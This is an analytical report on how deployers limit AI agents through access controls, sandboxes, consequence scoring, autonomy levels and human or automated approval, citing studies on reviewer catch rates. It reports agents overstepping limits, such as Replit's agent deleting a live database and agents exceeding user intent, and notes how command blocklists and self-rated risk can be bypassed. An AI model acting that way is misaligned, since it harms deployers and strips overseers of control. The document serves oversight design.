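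No product offers trust labels yet. Wang and colleagues describe them along six dimensions: what carries the label, its type, how it spreads to other data, who assigns it, what enforces it, and whether everything needs one. Half of the eight designs label data and other inputs, and the rest label tools or agents. Such labels could let a service refuse a payment that was based on text from an unknown sender. An ordinary permission to pay does not block such a payment.

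### Tools that can do almost anything

A shell, a program that runs typed commands, can let an agent bypass the limits set by its tool list. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that maintains its website. The retailer withholds the tools for deleting files, fetching web pages and sending email, but provides a shell so that the agent can run tests. The agent can now delete a folder, download a page or send a file to an outside server, each with one short command. It can do anything the shell's user account can do, regardless of the tool list. A browser logged in to company systems causes the same problem.

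Blocking particular commands helps only a little. For example, one list in the coding agent Claude Code matches `curl` and `wget`, two common download programs. A rule based on those names would miss a few lines of Python that download the same page.

Defenders of access limits reply that the retailer should limit what the shell can reach by running it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the retailer's other systems. NIST suggests a tightly controlled container, where the agent can run commands but has little access to anything else. The retailer could put a copy of the website's code inside, allow connections only to the server that supplies software packages, and leave out the credentials for the live site. The worst deletion would then destroy only a copy, which takes minutes to replace. Several products already use sandboxes. Claude Code can use sandboxing built into the operating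 system, and OpenAI's Codex runs in a container with no network access.

This reply is convincing, but it changes what the deployer should limit. For an agent with a shell, limits on targets, data and network destinations reduce risk far more than a limit on tools. The sandbox also has to contain the agent. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a vulnerability or find credentials left behind by mistake. For example, if the copied code includes a configuration file with the live site's password, the agent may be able to access the live site again once it has a network route.

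### Needs that appear during the task

Least privilege depends on the deployer knowing what a task requires. Booth and colleagues say it is an open question how to apply it when an agent's actions are not fully predictable at deployment. Wang and colleagues argue that permissions fixed in advance can't be a complete solution, because new sub-goals emerge while the agent works. For example, while investigating a slow checkout page, the website agent may discover that it needs the live server's logs and get stuck without them. But if the retailer grants access in advance, the agent always has access to customer data that it rarely needs.

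The usual reply is to grant access when it is needed and let it expire. For example, the agent could get permission to read only the checkout logs for one hour. Suppose the retailer grants one extra permission a week. If none expires, the agent has 52 after a year, but if each lasts a day, it never has more than one at a time.

Few products make it easy to limit an agent's access. Wang and colleagues find that users widen an agent's scope each time they click "always allow", and that only two of the products they examined let users narrow it again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which they trace to a sandbox that allowed changes to live systems during development work.

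The deployer also needs a way to decide on each new request. Sending them all to employees risks the alert fatigue that IMDA warns of. A fixed rule avoids this, but the deployer has to foresee the kinds of request, though not the exact ones, to write it. The retailer might grant read access to logs automatically and refer any request to change the live site to an employee. Temporary access therefore reduces the need for prediction but doesn't remove it, and works best when most unexpected needs are for data that isn't sensitive.

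### Harm within permitted access

An agent can also do harm with exactly the access it needs, because the check at the database establishes only that a request is permitted, not that it is a good idea. The retailer's contact agent has to edit addresses, so access limits cannot stop it from entering a fraudster's address for a customer. An agent that pays suppliers can pay the wrong one, or pay the right one ten times, and an agent that is allowed to read records and send replies can leak what it has read.

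One reply is to make permissions narrower. A token for a single customer at least confines a mistake to that customer. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, so the payment agent's token could include a maximum of $500. This is useful, but the deployer is now limiting the payment amount as well as access to the payment service. The access system is just a good place to enforce the limit on the amount.

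A better reply is that access limits leave the deployer fewer actions to assess. The earlier count gave 4,000 combinations for an agent with 10 tools. If its task needs only 3 tools, 2 target systems, 1 data class and 2 groups of recipients, limiting access to those leaves 12 combinations. An employee could examine all 12 in an afternoon and decide which need a cap or an approval step. This is a good reason to limit access first and then add other limits where they are needed.

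Limiting access first helps more when more of the agent's risk comes from access its task doesn't require. The website agent probably has a lot of access it doesn't need. But an agent whose only job is to pay invoices from one bank account may already have the minimum, and nearly all of its risk comes from the payments themselves.

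## The case for limiting consequences first

An agent that only pays invoices shows why some practitioners start by limiting consequences instead of access. Suppose the retailer runs two such agents with identical permissions on the same bank account. Each pays 400 invoices a month, averaging $3,000, and sends 1 in 200 to the wrong supplier. Both can set the payment date. One always chooses today, so the money leaves at once. The other always chooses tomorrow, and an employee who checks the queue each afternoon cancels nine in ten of the wrong payments. If the retailer recovers a third of any money sent by mistake, wrong payments cost it $4,000 a month with the first agent and $400 with the second.

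A review of access would show no difference between these agents, because they have the same tool, account and token. On the consequences-first view, the deployer should therefore rank actions by their effects, mainly by how hard they are to undo, how large they are and how many people they affect, and limit the worst most strictly. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a paper on insuring against agents' mistakes, add that the stakes also depend on the customer. In their model, an agent exposes $2,000 of assets on average when it works for a customer that mostly looks things up, and $250,000 for a financial operations team.

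### Twelve classes of action

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what an AI agent at a bank or insurer may do and how well it stays within those limits. Hsu formerly led the OCC, a US bank regulator. MLCommons, a non-profit, sponsors the work, which is still a draft and has had no field trials. One part of the record sorts actions into twelve classes.

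| Class | Example | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Score or simulate in memory | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write an email or a memo | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to resolve a case | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note, propose a code change | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
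| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a hold, block a card | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and amplifies other risks |
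| A12 Delegate | Create another agent, pass on credentials | Amplifies other risks |

The order mostly follows reversibility, but Hsu and colleagues also grade by consequence, so blocking a card comes after notifying a customer even though it is easier to undo. The last two classes may cause no loss by themselves, but they come at the end because an agent that can alter permissions or create other agents can expand the range of actions it can take beyond what the deployer's limits cover.

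For each deployment, the institution lists the classes it permits and those it prohibits. In one example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose a change, but may not merge the change, deploy it or alter access controls. The limit falls between A5 and A6, where mistakes start to become hard to undo. A reviewer can reject a bad proposal in a few minutes, whereas a bad merge may already have spread into other people's work.

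Hsu and colleagues conclude that, on the action axis alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is a lower risk than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The reading agent might run 10,000 queries overnight with nobody watching and leave every record unchanged, while one careless click on the copilot's draft is enough to send money that the bank can't get back.

The claim doesn't follow directly from the table, though, because drafting is in class A3 and counts as fully reversible. It follows only if the deployer classifies the copilot by the transfer that the click releases, which is in A9. That seems right. A draft is harmless if someone reads it, so the deployer should consider what happens when the approver doesn't. Hsu and colleagues take a similar approach to autonomy, treating an agent whose reviewers approve everything by reflex as less supervised than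 its settings suggest.

### Irreversibility as a gate

Classes give an order but don't show how much worse one action is than another. Xu and colleagues assign numbers. They score each action in a trace, which is the record of what an agent did during a task, using the formula

r = α × (w₁β + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

Here α is the action's irreversibility, from 0 to 1. The other terms are its blast radius (β, rescaled to lie below 1), the uncertainty about whether it is right (γ), its position in the task (δ) and how clearly one could tell from the logs that the agent caused any loss (ε). The weights w add up to 1 and vary by field. For coding they are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25.

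α multiplies everything else, so a read action, which has an α of 0.00, scores zero however many records it touches. A database insert with rollback gets 0.20, an external message 0.80 and a permanent deletion 1.00. Actions that can be undone get a lower α. Writing to a file under version control, which keeps every earlier copy, gets 0.10, compared with 0.60 for a file without it. Deletion with a restore path still gets 0.70, perhaps because restoring takes time and may fail.

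In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then runs a migration, a bulk rewrite of records, on a live database. It takes ten actions. Eight of them read, test or verify, and score zero. The code edit scores 0.081. The migration has an α of 0.90 and scores

0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621

The score for the whole task is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average score among the worst actions, here only the migration. The model converts the result, 0.290, into a 22% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. A simple average over the ten actions would have been 0.070, largely hiding the dangerous step among the eight harmless ones. A deployer could use the same numbers to stop the agent just before the migration and let everything else run.

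Xu and colleagues tested whether this kind of score helps decide when to intervene. They took 1,000 real coding-agent runs from the SWE-smith collection and used fixed rules to assign each a dollar loss. They compared a blacklist, which intervened whenever the agent took a delete, database or financial action, with a rule that intervened only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of intervening. The blacklist interrupted 25.7% of runs, and the average loss in the worst 5% of runs was $5,018. The expected-saving rule interrupted 18.8% and reduced that loss to $3,069, 72% lower than with no intervention. A panel of AI reviewers did about as well but had to review 51.3% of runs.

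This is the most direct evidence that limits based on consequences can outperform limits based on types of tool, but it is weak. The same rules estimated the losses and determined when the system intervened, so the test partly compares the rules with themselves. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but worked from a sheet that already contained suggested answers. Xu and colleagues say the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses, which they calibrated from public incidents because no insurance claims for agents were available.

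Their evidence for irreversibility in particular is weaker still. Leaving irreversibility out of the score lowered the rank correlation between estimated and true failure probability from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than leaving out blast radius or uncertainty. But they used simulated data and had generated each action's irreversibility from its true failure probability.

On 5,000 real runs, the score separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.637, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple model based only on which tools the agent had called reached 0.658. Supporters of access limits could cite this result, although failing a coding task is not the same as causing harm. Xu and colleagues prefer their score because a customer or claims adjuster can see why an action scored highly, and they don't claim that it is the best predictor.

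### A score that adds instead

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, score whole systems instead of single actions. Their Agentic Risk Score is a weighted sum of autonomy (A), reversibility (R), blast radius (B) and policy mutability (M), which is how often the system's decision rules change, for example through retraining:

ARS = w_A A + w_R R + w_B B + w_M M

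Each dimension gets a score of 1, 2 or 3. Each institution chooses its own weights, which add up to 1. If the weighted score reaches a provisional threshold of 2.5, engineering controls such as drift monitoring and a kill switch become mandatory.

The sum only makes sense if a higher score means more risk on every dimension. Aldridge and Krawciw score autonomy, blast radius and mutability this way, but they score reversibility inconsistently. They give a 1 to an agent that declines suspicious payments because the harm to a wrongly declined customer "cannot be undone", but a 2 to 3 to a heavily leveraged hedge fund because its reversibility is "impaired". On the scale they use for the payments agent, an action that is harder to undo gets a lower risk score.

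The direction of the reversibility scale can change whether controls are mandatory for the fraud agent. The agent scores 3 for autonomy and 2 to 3 each for blast radius and mutability. If 3 means easiest to undo, the agent scores 1 for reversibility. With equal weights, its total is then between 2.0 and 2.5, so it reaches the threshold for mandatory controls only at the top of the range. If 3 means hardest to undo, its total is between 2.5 and 3.0, and the controls are always mandatory. A deployer that uses this score should rename the dimension "irreversibility" before filling it in.

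The corrected score has another problem. Suppose an agent prepares the permanent deletion of 200,000 dormant customer accounts, an employee approves it, and nobody ever retrains the model. The agent scores 1 for autonomy, 3 for irreversibility, 3 for blast radius and 1 for mutability. With equal weights,

(1 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.0

so it escapes the threshold despite having the worst possible score on both measures of consequence. To reach 2.5, irreversibility and blast radius would need three-quarters of the weight between them.

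Aldridge and Krawciw provide a real case close to this one. For comparison, they score Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by people, whose reported assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks in July 2026. It gets 1 for autonomy, 2 to 3 for reversibility, 3 for blast radius and 1 for mutability. They note that scoring only autonomy and mutability would make the fund look far too safe, and conclude that the four dimensions are not interchangeable. But a weighted sum makes them interchangeable. With equal weights, one point less of autonomy cancels one point more of blast radius, and the fund still scores at most 2.0 on all four dimensions together. Aldridge and Krawciw do describe the score as "a triage instrument, not a validated risk metric", and a deployer should not use it for more than triage.

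### Sums, gates and vetoes

A deployer can also use a veto, a rule that stops an action based on its value on one dimension alone. The table below applies a sum, a gate and a veto to four actions, simplified to two dimensions. The irreversibility values come from Xu and colleagues, and the blast radius values are invented.

| Action | Irreversibility | Blast radius | Sum (average) | Gate (product) | Veto at 0.80 |
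|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 200,000 customer records | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Allowed |
| Add a note to all 200,000 accounts, with rollback | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Allowed |
| Email one customer | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.08 | Stopped |
| Permanently delete all 200,000 accounts | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Stopped |

All three methods catch the mass deletion, but each handles some other actions badly. The sum gives a higher score to a note that one command can remove than to an email that nobody can recall. The gate reasonably gives both low scores, but it also gives zero to reading every record. The veto stops every email, so at 50 requests a day an employee would have to approve about 1,500 a month.

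Vetoes therefore suit actions that are disastrous and that the agent rarely or never needs. Hsu and colleagues rely on them heavily. Their record contains a list of prohibited actions and a set of "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. For an agent that investigates possible financial crime, one floor is that it never invents a fact in a draft report. Hsu and colleagues also keep test results separate instead of combining them into one score. A deployer could reasonably use vetoes for a handful of actions, such as mass deletion, and a gate to decide which of the rest deserve attention.

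A deployer can also limit the size of the actions an agent takes by itself. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that a customer-facing agent should refer an action to a person unless its consequence, usually measured in dollars, is below a fixed ceiling. The ceiling applies regardless of the model's confidence, since a model can be confident and still misread a customer's request. A $100 ceiling limits the loss from one wrong refund to $100, so, like an access limit, it doesn't depend on an estimate of how often the agent errs. Many $99 refunds can still add up, so Aldridge and Krawciw also cap the total over a period, and a deployer could extend such a cap to its whole fleet of agents.

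### Permanent harm from reading

The most serious problem for this view is that its supporters tend to treat reading as harmless, even though disclosure is permanent. Under the gate, reading 200,000 customers' home addresses scores the same as reading a public price list. Hsu and colleagues mark reversibility as "not applicable" for reading, and explain in a footnote that this ignores leaks and theft through security weaknesses, which their record doesn't cover.

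A defender could reply that an agent can't leak data without sending it, and that both schemes rank sending as severe. If the retailer controls what its agent sends, the agent can read freely.

That works only if the data stays inside the organisation until the agent sends it. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical bank where a model hosted by another company summarises fraud cases. At first the model receives only a transaction number and a risk score. A later software change also passes it the full case notes, which include an unmasked account number. The data has left the bank, although the agent has only read it. Their remedy is a list of fields that the bank must never pass to an outside model, such as card numbers and government ID numbers. This limits access, and the bank would not have arrived at it by ranking the agent's actions by reversibility.

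Hsu and colleagues include a separate "data authority" entry in each agent's record for the sensitivity of the data it may access. They accept that this sensitivity can materially raise the risk of a read-only agent, but they give no rule for how much. An autonomous agent that reads every customer's medical claims may well be a greater risk than a copilot that drafts $200 transfers, so their comparison holds only on the action axis.

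An agent's messages can also cause harm by influencing what people do. In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. He paid full fare, the airline refused the discount, and a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him $812.02. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a ceiling on the agent's own transactions would not have applied, because the chatbot made none. They would count any customer action that the deployer could reasonably foresee. This is fair but hard to automate, since a program would have to estimate what each sentence might lead someone to do. The twelve classes handle this case better because they put any message to a customer in A7, regardless of its monetary value.

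### Reversible for whom, and for how long

Two of the proposals disagree about whether nearly the same action can be reversed. Hsu and colleagues call blocking a card partially reversible, while Aldridge and Krawciw say that nobody can undo the harm of declining a legitimate payment. Each is right from a different point of view. The bank can unblock the card in seconds, but the customer may already have missed a flight. A deployer that grades reversibility only by its own records will underrate harm to other people, so it should grade each action from the point of view of whoever bears the loss.

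Reversibility also depends on the setting. The retailer can reverse an edit to its database only while it still has a backup from before the edit. Suppose it keeps backups for 30 days, and each day there is a 5% chance that someone notices a given wrong edit. About 21% of wrong edits (0.95³⁰) would then go unnoticed for all 30 days and become permanent. If the retailer keeps backups for 90 days, the share falls to about 1%. In this case, keeping backups longer would reduce the risk without restricting the agent.

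Xu and colleagues treat their values as defaults and tell deployers to override them where backups, transaction logs or approval steps change what someone can undo. This answers part of the objection, but a deployer may enter 0.20 because a rollback feature exists, without knowing whether it works. Hsu and colleagues would test whether the agent's environment can recover and how long it takes, and they count rollback among the controls that someone has to verify. A retailer could run a simple version of this test by having the agent make 100 wrong edits to a copy of the database and asking an employee to find and reverse them.

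### Who sets the weights

The numbers in these schemes are judgements. Aldridge and Krawciw leave the weights to each institution, so two banks could score the same agent on opposite sides of 2.5. Xu and colleagues publish weights, but chose them for insurance. In finance, half the weight goes to how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused the loss. A committed payment with an α of 0.90, a rescaled blast radius of 0.7, uncertainty of 0.4 and a timing value of 0.8 scores about 0.68 if the logs are clear (0.9), but about 0.32 if they are poor (0.1).

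An insurer has reason to give more weight to losses that someone can trace to the agent, because it pays only for those. A deployer bears the loss either way, and a loss it can't trace is probably harder to stop. A deployer that copied these weights would put looser limits on the payments it understands least, so it should drop the attribution term or reverse it. The timing term also needs checking, because the paper's rubric gives more weight to earlier irreversible actions while its algorithm gives more to later ones.

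Xu and colleagues answer that anyone can inspect their rules and replace a number they disagree with. They also repeated their comparison 500 times, varying the assumed losses, review costs and classification of tools, but not these weights. They call the result a sensitivity analysis, not proof of robustness.

Hsu and colleagues avoid weights, but they still have to judge each action's class, and they expect borderline cases to take up committee time. For example, adding a case note is in A5, but if another system automatically closes any case with a certain note, adding that note could equally be in A6. They propose to check the scheme by having reviewers independently classify the same example deployments and seeing whether they agree.

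## The case for limiting independence first

A deployer writes access limits and grades consequences before the agent receives its first real request, so both can miss a case that nobody thought of. Suppose one of the retailer's customers dies, and his daughter emails the contact-details agent from his account, asking it to put her phone number and address on his record. She has his phone, so she can supply the confirmation code. The agent is allowed to edit both fields, the edit affects one record, and an employee could reverse it the next day, so no limit on access or consequences stops it. An employee who read the email would probably ask for proof that she is allowed to manage the account.

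Some practitioners therefore limit an agent's independence first. They decide which actions it may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may only recommend.

### What approval adds

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate with three stages. Deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. An action that nobody anticipated would go ahead if the deployer had only a list of prohibitions, but the gate sends it to a person, provided the allow rules are narrow. The daughter's request would get through under a rule that allows all edits to contact details, but not under one that allows only spelling corrections.

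Approval also keeps someone accountable, because the log records who agreed. That accountability means little unless the approval covers exactly what the agent then does. In the fictional bank that Cuneo and colleagues describe, each approval applies to one account, payee, amount, currency and date, and any change requires a new approval.

A deployer can also change an agent's independence without rebuilding it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for developers, recommends expanding independence in phases. For example, a coding agent starts by only proposing changes. It can later merge low-risk changes after automated checks, then deploy to a test environment, and finally deploy to the live system with approval for each deployment.

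### Two scales of independence

Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. For agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels. The table compares Feng and colleagues' levels with the Risk-Aligned Independence Levels (RAIL), which Cuneo and colleagues proposed in September 2026. Each column runs from least to most independent, but levels in the same row are not equivalent.

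| Feng and colleagues: the user's role | RAIL: what the deployer authorises |
|---|---|
| L1 Operator: directs the work, and the agent helps on request | 0 Assist: retrieve and summarise information |
| L2 Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | 1 Recommend: analyse and advise, while a person decides and acts |
| L3 Consultant: gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads | 2 Act with approval: take consequential external actions once a person approves each one |
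| L4 Approver: steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off | 3 Bounded autonomous: take a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval |
| L5 Observer: can watch the agent and shut it off | 4 High-authority autonomous: coordinate broader tasks under supervision |

The two scales can rank the same agent quite differently. Suppose an invoice agent prepares each payment by itself and stops only for an employee to approve it. The agent is at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, one step from the top, because the user only approves payments. It is at 2 on the RAIL scale, in the middle, because it can't pay anyone without approval. A contract that permits "level 4" therefore has to name the scale.

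Cuneo and colleagues also say that a risk score does not automatically set the level. If the retailer rates address changes as high risk, it could require approval for them, which lowers the agent's independence, or it could remove the agent's access to addresses and let it edit only phone numbers. The score doesn't show which is better. "RAIL 2" also doesn't show which suppliers an agent may pay or how much, which is why the operating envelope takes precedence.

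Feng and colleagues give another reason not to treat a level as a measure of risk. They compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. If any user would click "approve", the two agents are about equally risky.

One proposed way to find an agent's level is to run it on a set of tasks with no help, then add approvals, then consultation, until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work. An agent that needs no help may still do damage while finishing its work, so a deployer should not grant independence on this basis alone.

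### Act, ask or stop

Armesto and Kolb offer a rule for individual actions, the *delegation envelope*. It contains only what the agent may do alone, so it is narrower than the operating envelope. The agent acts if an action is inside the delegation envelope, asks if it is at the boundary, and either escalates the decision to someone with authority or does nothing if it is outside.

The paper's example is an agent that rebooks an employee's flight after a meeting moves. If the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, the agent may hold a seat and draft a message to the employee. It asks about fare increases close to the cap. It escalates international trips, visa problems and increases above the cap, and it may not buy a ticket without approval. The paper doesn't specify how close to the cap an increase must be before the agent asks, so a deployer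 would have to choose a range, such as $180 to $200.

Often the agent can't be sure that an action meets the conditions. Armesto and Kolb therefore let it act alone only if

P(the action meets every condition) ≥ α(R)

where R is the action's severity and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. They leave the values open and have not tested the rule in a deployment. One simple way to set them is to compare the expected loss from acting with the cost of asking. If p is the probability that the action meets the conditions, h is the harm if it doesn't, and c is the cost of asking, then acting alone is cheaper when (1 − p) × h is at most c, which means

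p ≥ 1 − c/h

Suppose a wrong phone number costs the retailer $40 to fix, an address change that sends parcels to a fraudster costs $6,000, and asking an employee costs $2. The agent then needs to be at least 95% confident to change a phone number without asking, and at least 99.97% confident to change an address. If it is 98% confident about both, the expected loss from acting without asking is 80 cents for the phone number and $120 for the address, so it should change the phone number and ask about the address.

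The weak point is the 98% estimate, because a convincing fraudulent email can make a model very confident. Armesto and Kolb accept that such estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed. Microsoft's sample code has a similar flaw, since it skips human approval when the risk rating in the agent's own plan is "low". Elsewhere in the same unit, Microsoft suggests the safer method of treating any change to certain folders as high risk by default. The retailer could likewise send every address change to an employee, whatever the agent's confidence.

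### One scale for several things

The main objection to levels is that a single number combines things that a deployer should decide separately. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, makes this criticism of a four-step scale from Amazon Web Services. The scale runs from read-only agents that a person starts to fully autonomous agents that start themselves. Agents at higher steps can change more and are supervised less, so the scale has no obvious place for an agent that can change a lot but is closely supervised.

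Huang's example is an agent that watches a company's payments for fraud. It examines millions of transactions a day without supervision, but can only flag them. Approving each query would be pointless at that volume, so Huang recommends a cap of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert when one session accesses more than 50,000 customer records. An agent that can change settings but needs approval each time needs different controls, such as a dry run before each change and a way to roll it back. Huang therefore proposes a grid with access (read, write or both) on one axis and independence (low, medium or high) on the other.

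His risk score then merges the axes again by multiplying 1, 2 or 3 for data operations by 1, 2 or 3 for independence. An unsupervised agent that only reads gets 1 × 3 = 3, the same as a closely supervised one that reads and writes (3 × 1 = 3). He calls the fraud agent "inherently lower risk" than a write-only agent that needs approval, but the fraud agent scores 3 and the write-only agent scores 2. The grid is still useful to a deployer without the score.

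The objection applies less to Feng and colleagues, who separate what an agent can do from how much it does without its user. It applies more strongly to RAIL, where an agent that answers one question on request and an agent that reads records all night can both be at level 0. Cuneo and colleagues can reply that the envelope would record the difference, but then the level adds little.

Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency*, a workshop paper of "blue sky" ideas, divides autonomy into eight functions: perception, modelling, planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration of other agents, memory and learning. An agent can be highly independent in some and tightly supervised in others. Donnat gives no scoring method, but a simple one shows that agents with the same total can pose different risks. If each function is scored from 1 to 3, a strategic adviser with 3 for planning, 1 for execution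 and 2 for everything else totals 16. So does a trading agent that follows a human-written plan but places every order itself, with 1 for planning, 3 for execution and 2 for everything else. The adviser's bad idea loses no money until someone acts on it, while the trading agent can lose money within seconds. Requiring approval for each order would address the trading agent's risk but not the adviser's.

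Donnat adds that functions interact. An agent that chooses what to monitor and can also create other agents could find and exploit opportunities with no one involved, a different risk from either ability alone. But eight functions with three settings each give 6,561 configurations, which few deployers will want to compare. The list is more useful as a reminder of what to check. For example, a retailer that checks only approvals might not notice that its agent decides for itself what to remember about customers.

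### How well people catch errors

The case for approval depends on reviewers noticing bad requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they object when they have something worth reading.

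A better measure is the share of dangerous requests that people reject. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding session and replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results while arguing for an automated reviewer, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, so employees protecting their own systems may catch more, but neither fact explains the decline over a session as easily.

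Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt helps. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one request, a user had told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different prompt.

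| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

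Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the benefit may not be real. With the extra information, reviewers took about twice as long per decision and rejected more safe requests.

Even with the short description, these volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. This is likely in part because half the requests they reviewed were unsafe, which gave them reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to conditions in most workplaces. So people handling routine approvals would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests than the table's high rates suggest.

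Many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions in its coding agent start with permission checks off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only show that the user is tired.

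A low catch rate also lowers the confidence threshold below which the agent should ask. If employees catch only a share q of errors, asking prevents that share of the loss, and the threshold becomes 1 − c/(q × h). With q at 13.6%, the agent should ask about a phone number only when its confidence is below 63%, instead of 95%. It should still ask about the address change, but asking leaves about $104 of the $120 expected loss. When reviewers are inattentive, that is a reason to ask less often about small matters and to use some other limit on severe ones.

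### Fewer requests, better placed

Defenders of approval can accept these results and reply that most deployers require approval for the wrong actions. The invoice agent that pays at once costs the retailer $4,000 a month in wrong payments. If an employee approves all 400 invoices at $1 of time each and catches 13.6% of the errors, the retailer spends $400 to save $544. If the employee instead reviews only the 40 invoices with a new or changed bank account, which include three-quarters of the wrong payments, and spends $5 of time on each, the review costs $200. Catching three-quarters of the errors among them, roughly the best result in Hossain and colleagues' study, would save $2,250, and catching 30% would save $900. These catch rates come from other kinds of work, but at either rate the retailer would gain much more by requesting fewer approvals.

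Some products already reduce requests this way. Wang and colleagues describe coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, that act freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only when an operation would reach outside it. Other tools let a reviewer edit an action before approving it, which helps when, for example, a payment has the right supplier but the wrong amount. A deployer can check whether its approval points are well placed by measuring what Armesto and Kolb call escalation precision, the share of escalations in which review changed the outcome or confirmed that approval was required. If employees changed 2 of the last 1,000 requests and no rule required approval for the rest, the deployer should probably remove most of those requests.

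Asking less often does not automatically work, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that users wrote in advance with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People explicitly approved most of the overreach while the agent was running. An "ask me" rule only postpones the decision, and the person who answers may be just as inattentive as before.

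Another option is to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that top users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, which covers the same Anthropic research, new users interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users approve more actions automatically. Interrupting can stop a coding agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but it is little help with a payment that goes through before anyone reacts.

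A deployer can also let a second model handle routine approvals. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, and its performance did not decline over a session. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

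These figures come from the vendor, but they suggest that a model can screen routine commands better than a tired person can. Because the model cannot take responsibility for those commands, a retailer that wants approval for the sake of accountability would still need to name an employee who answers for the reviewing model's settings. Anthropic itself still advises having a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

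## Whether limits hold when dimensions interact

Limits on access, consequences and independence, like the operating envelope defined earlier, usually apply to one action at a time. But some harms come from several actions together, so a deployer can check every action correctly and still get a result it would never have permitted.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) names this failure, in which every step complies with the rule for that step but the workflow as a whole breaks the organisation's policy. The conceptual paper reports no experiment, but its main claim is a matter of logic. If a policy depends on facts that aren't available to a check on one step, making that check more accurate won't help.

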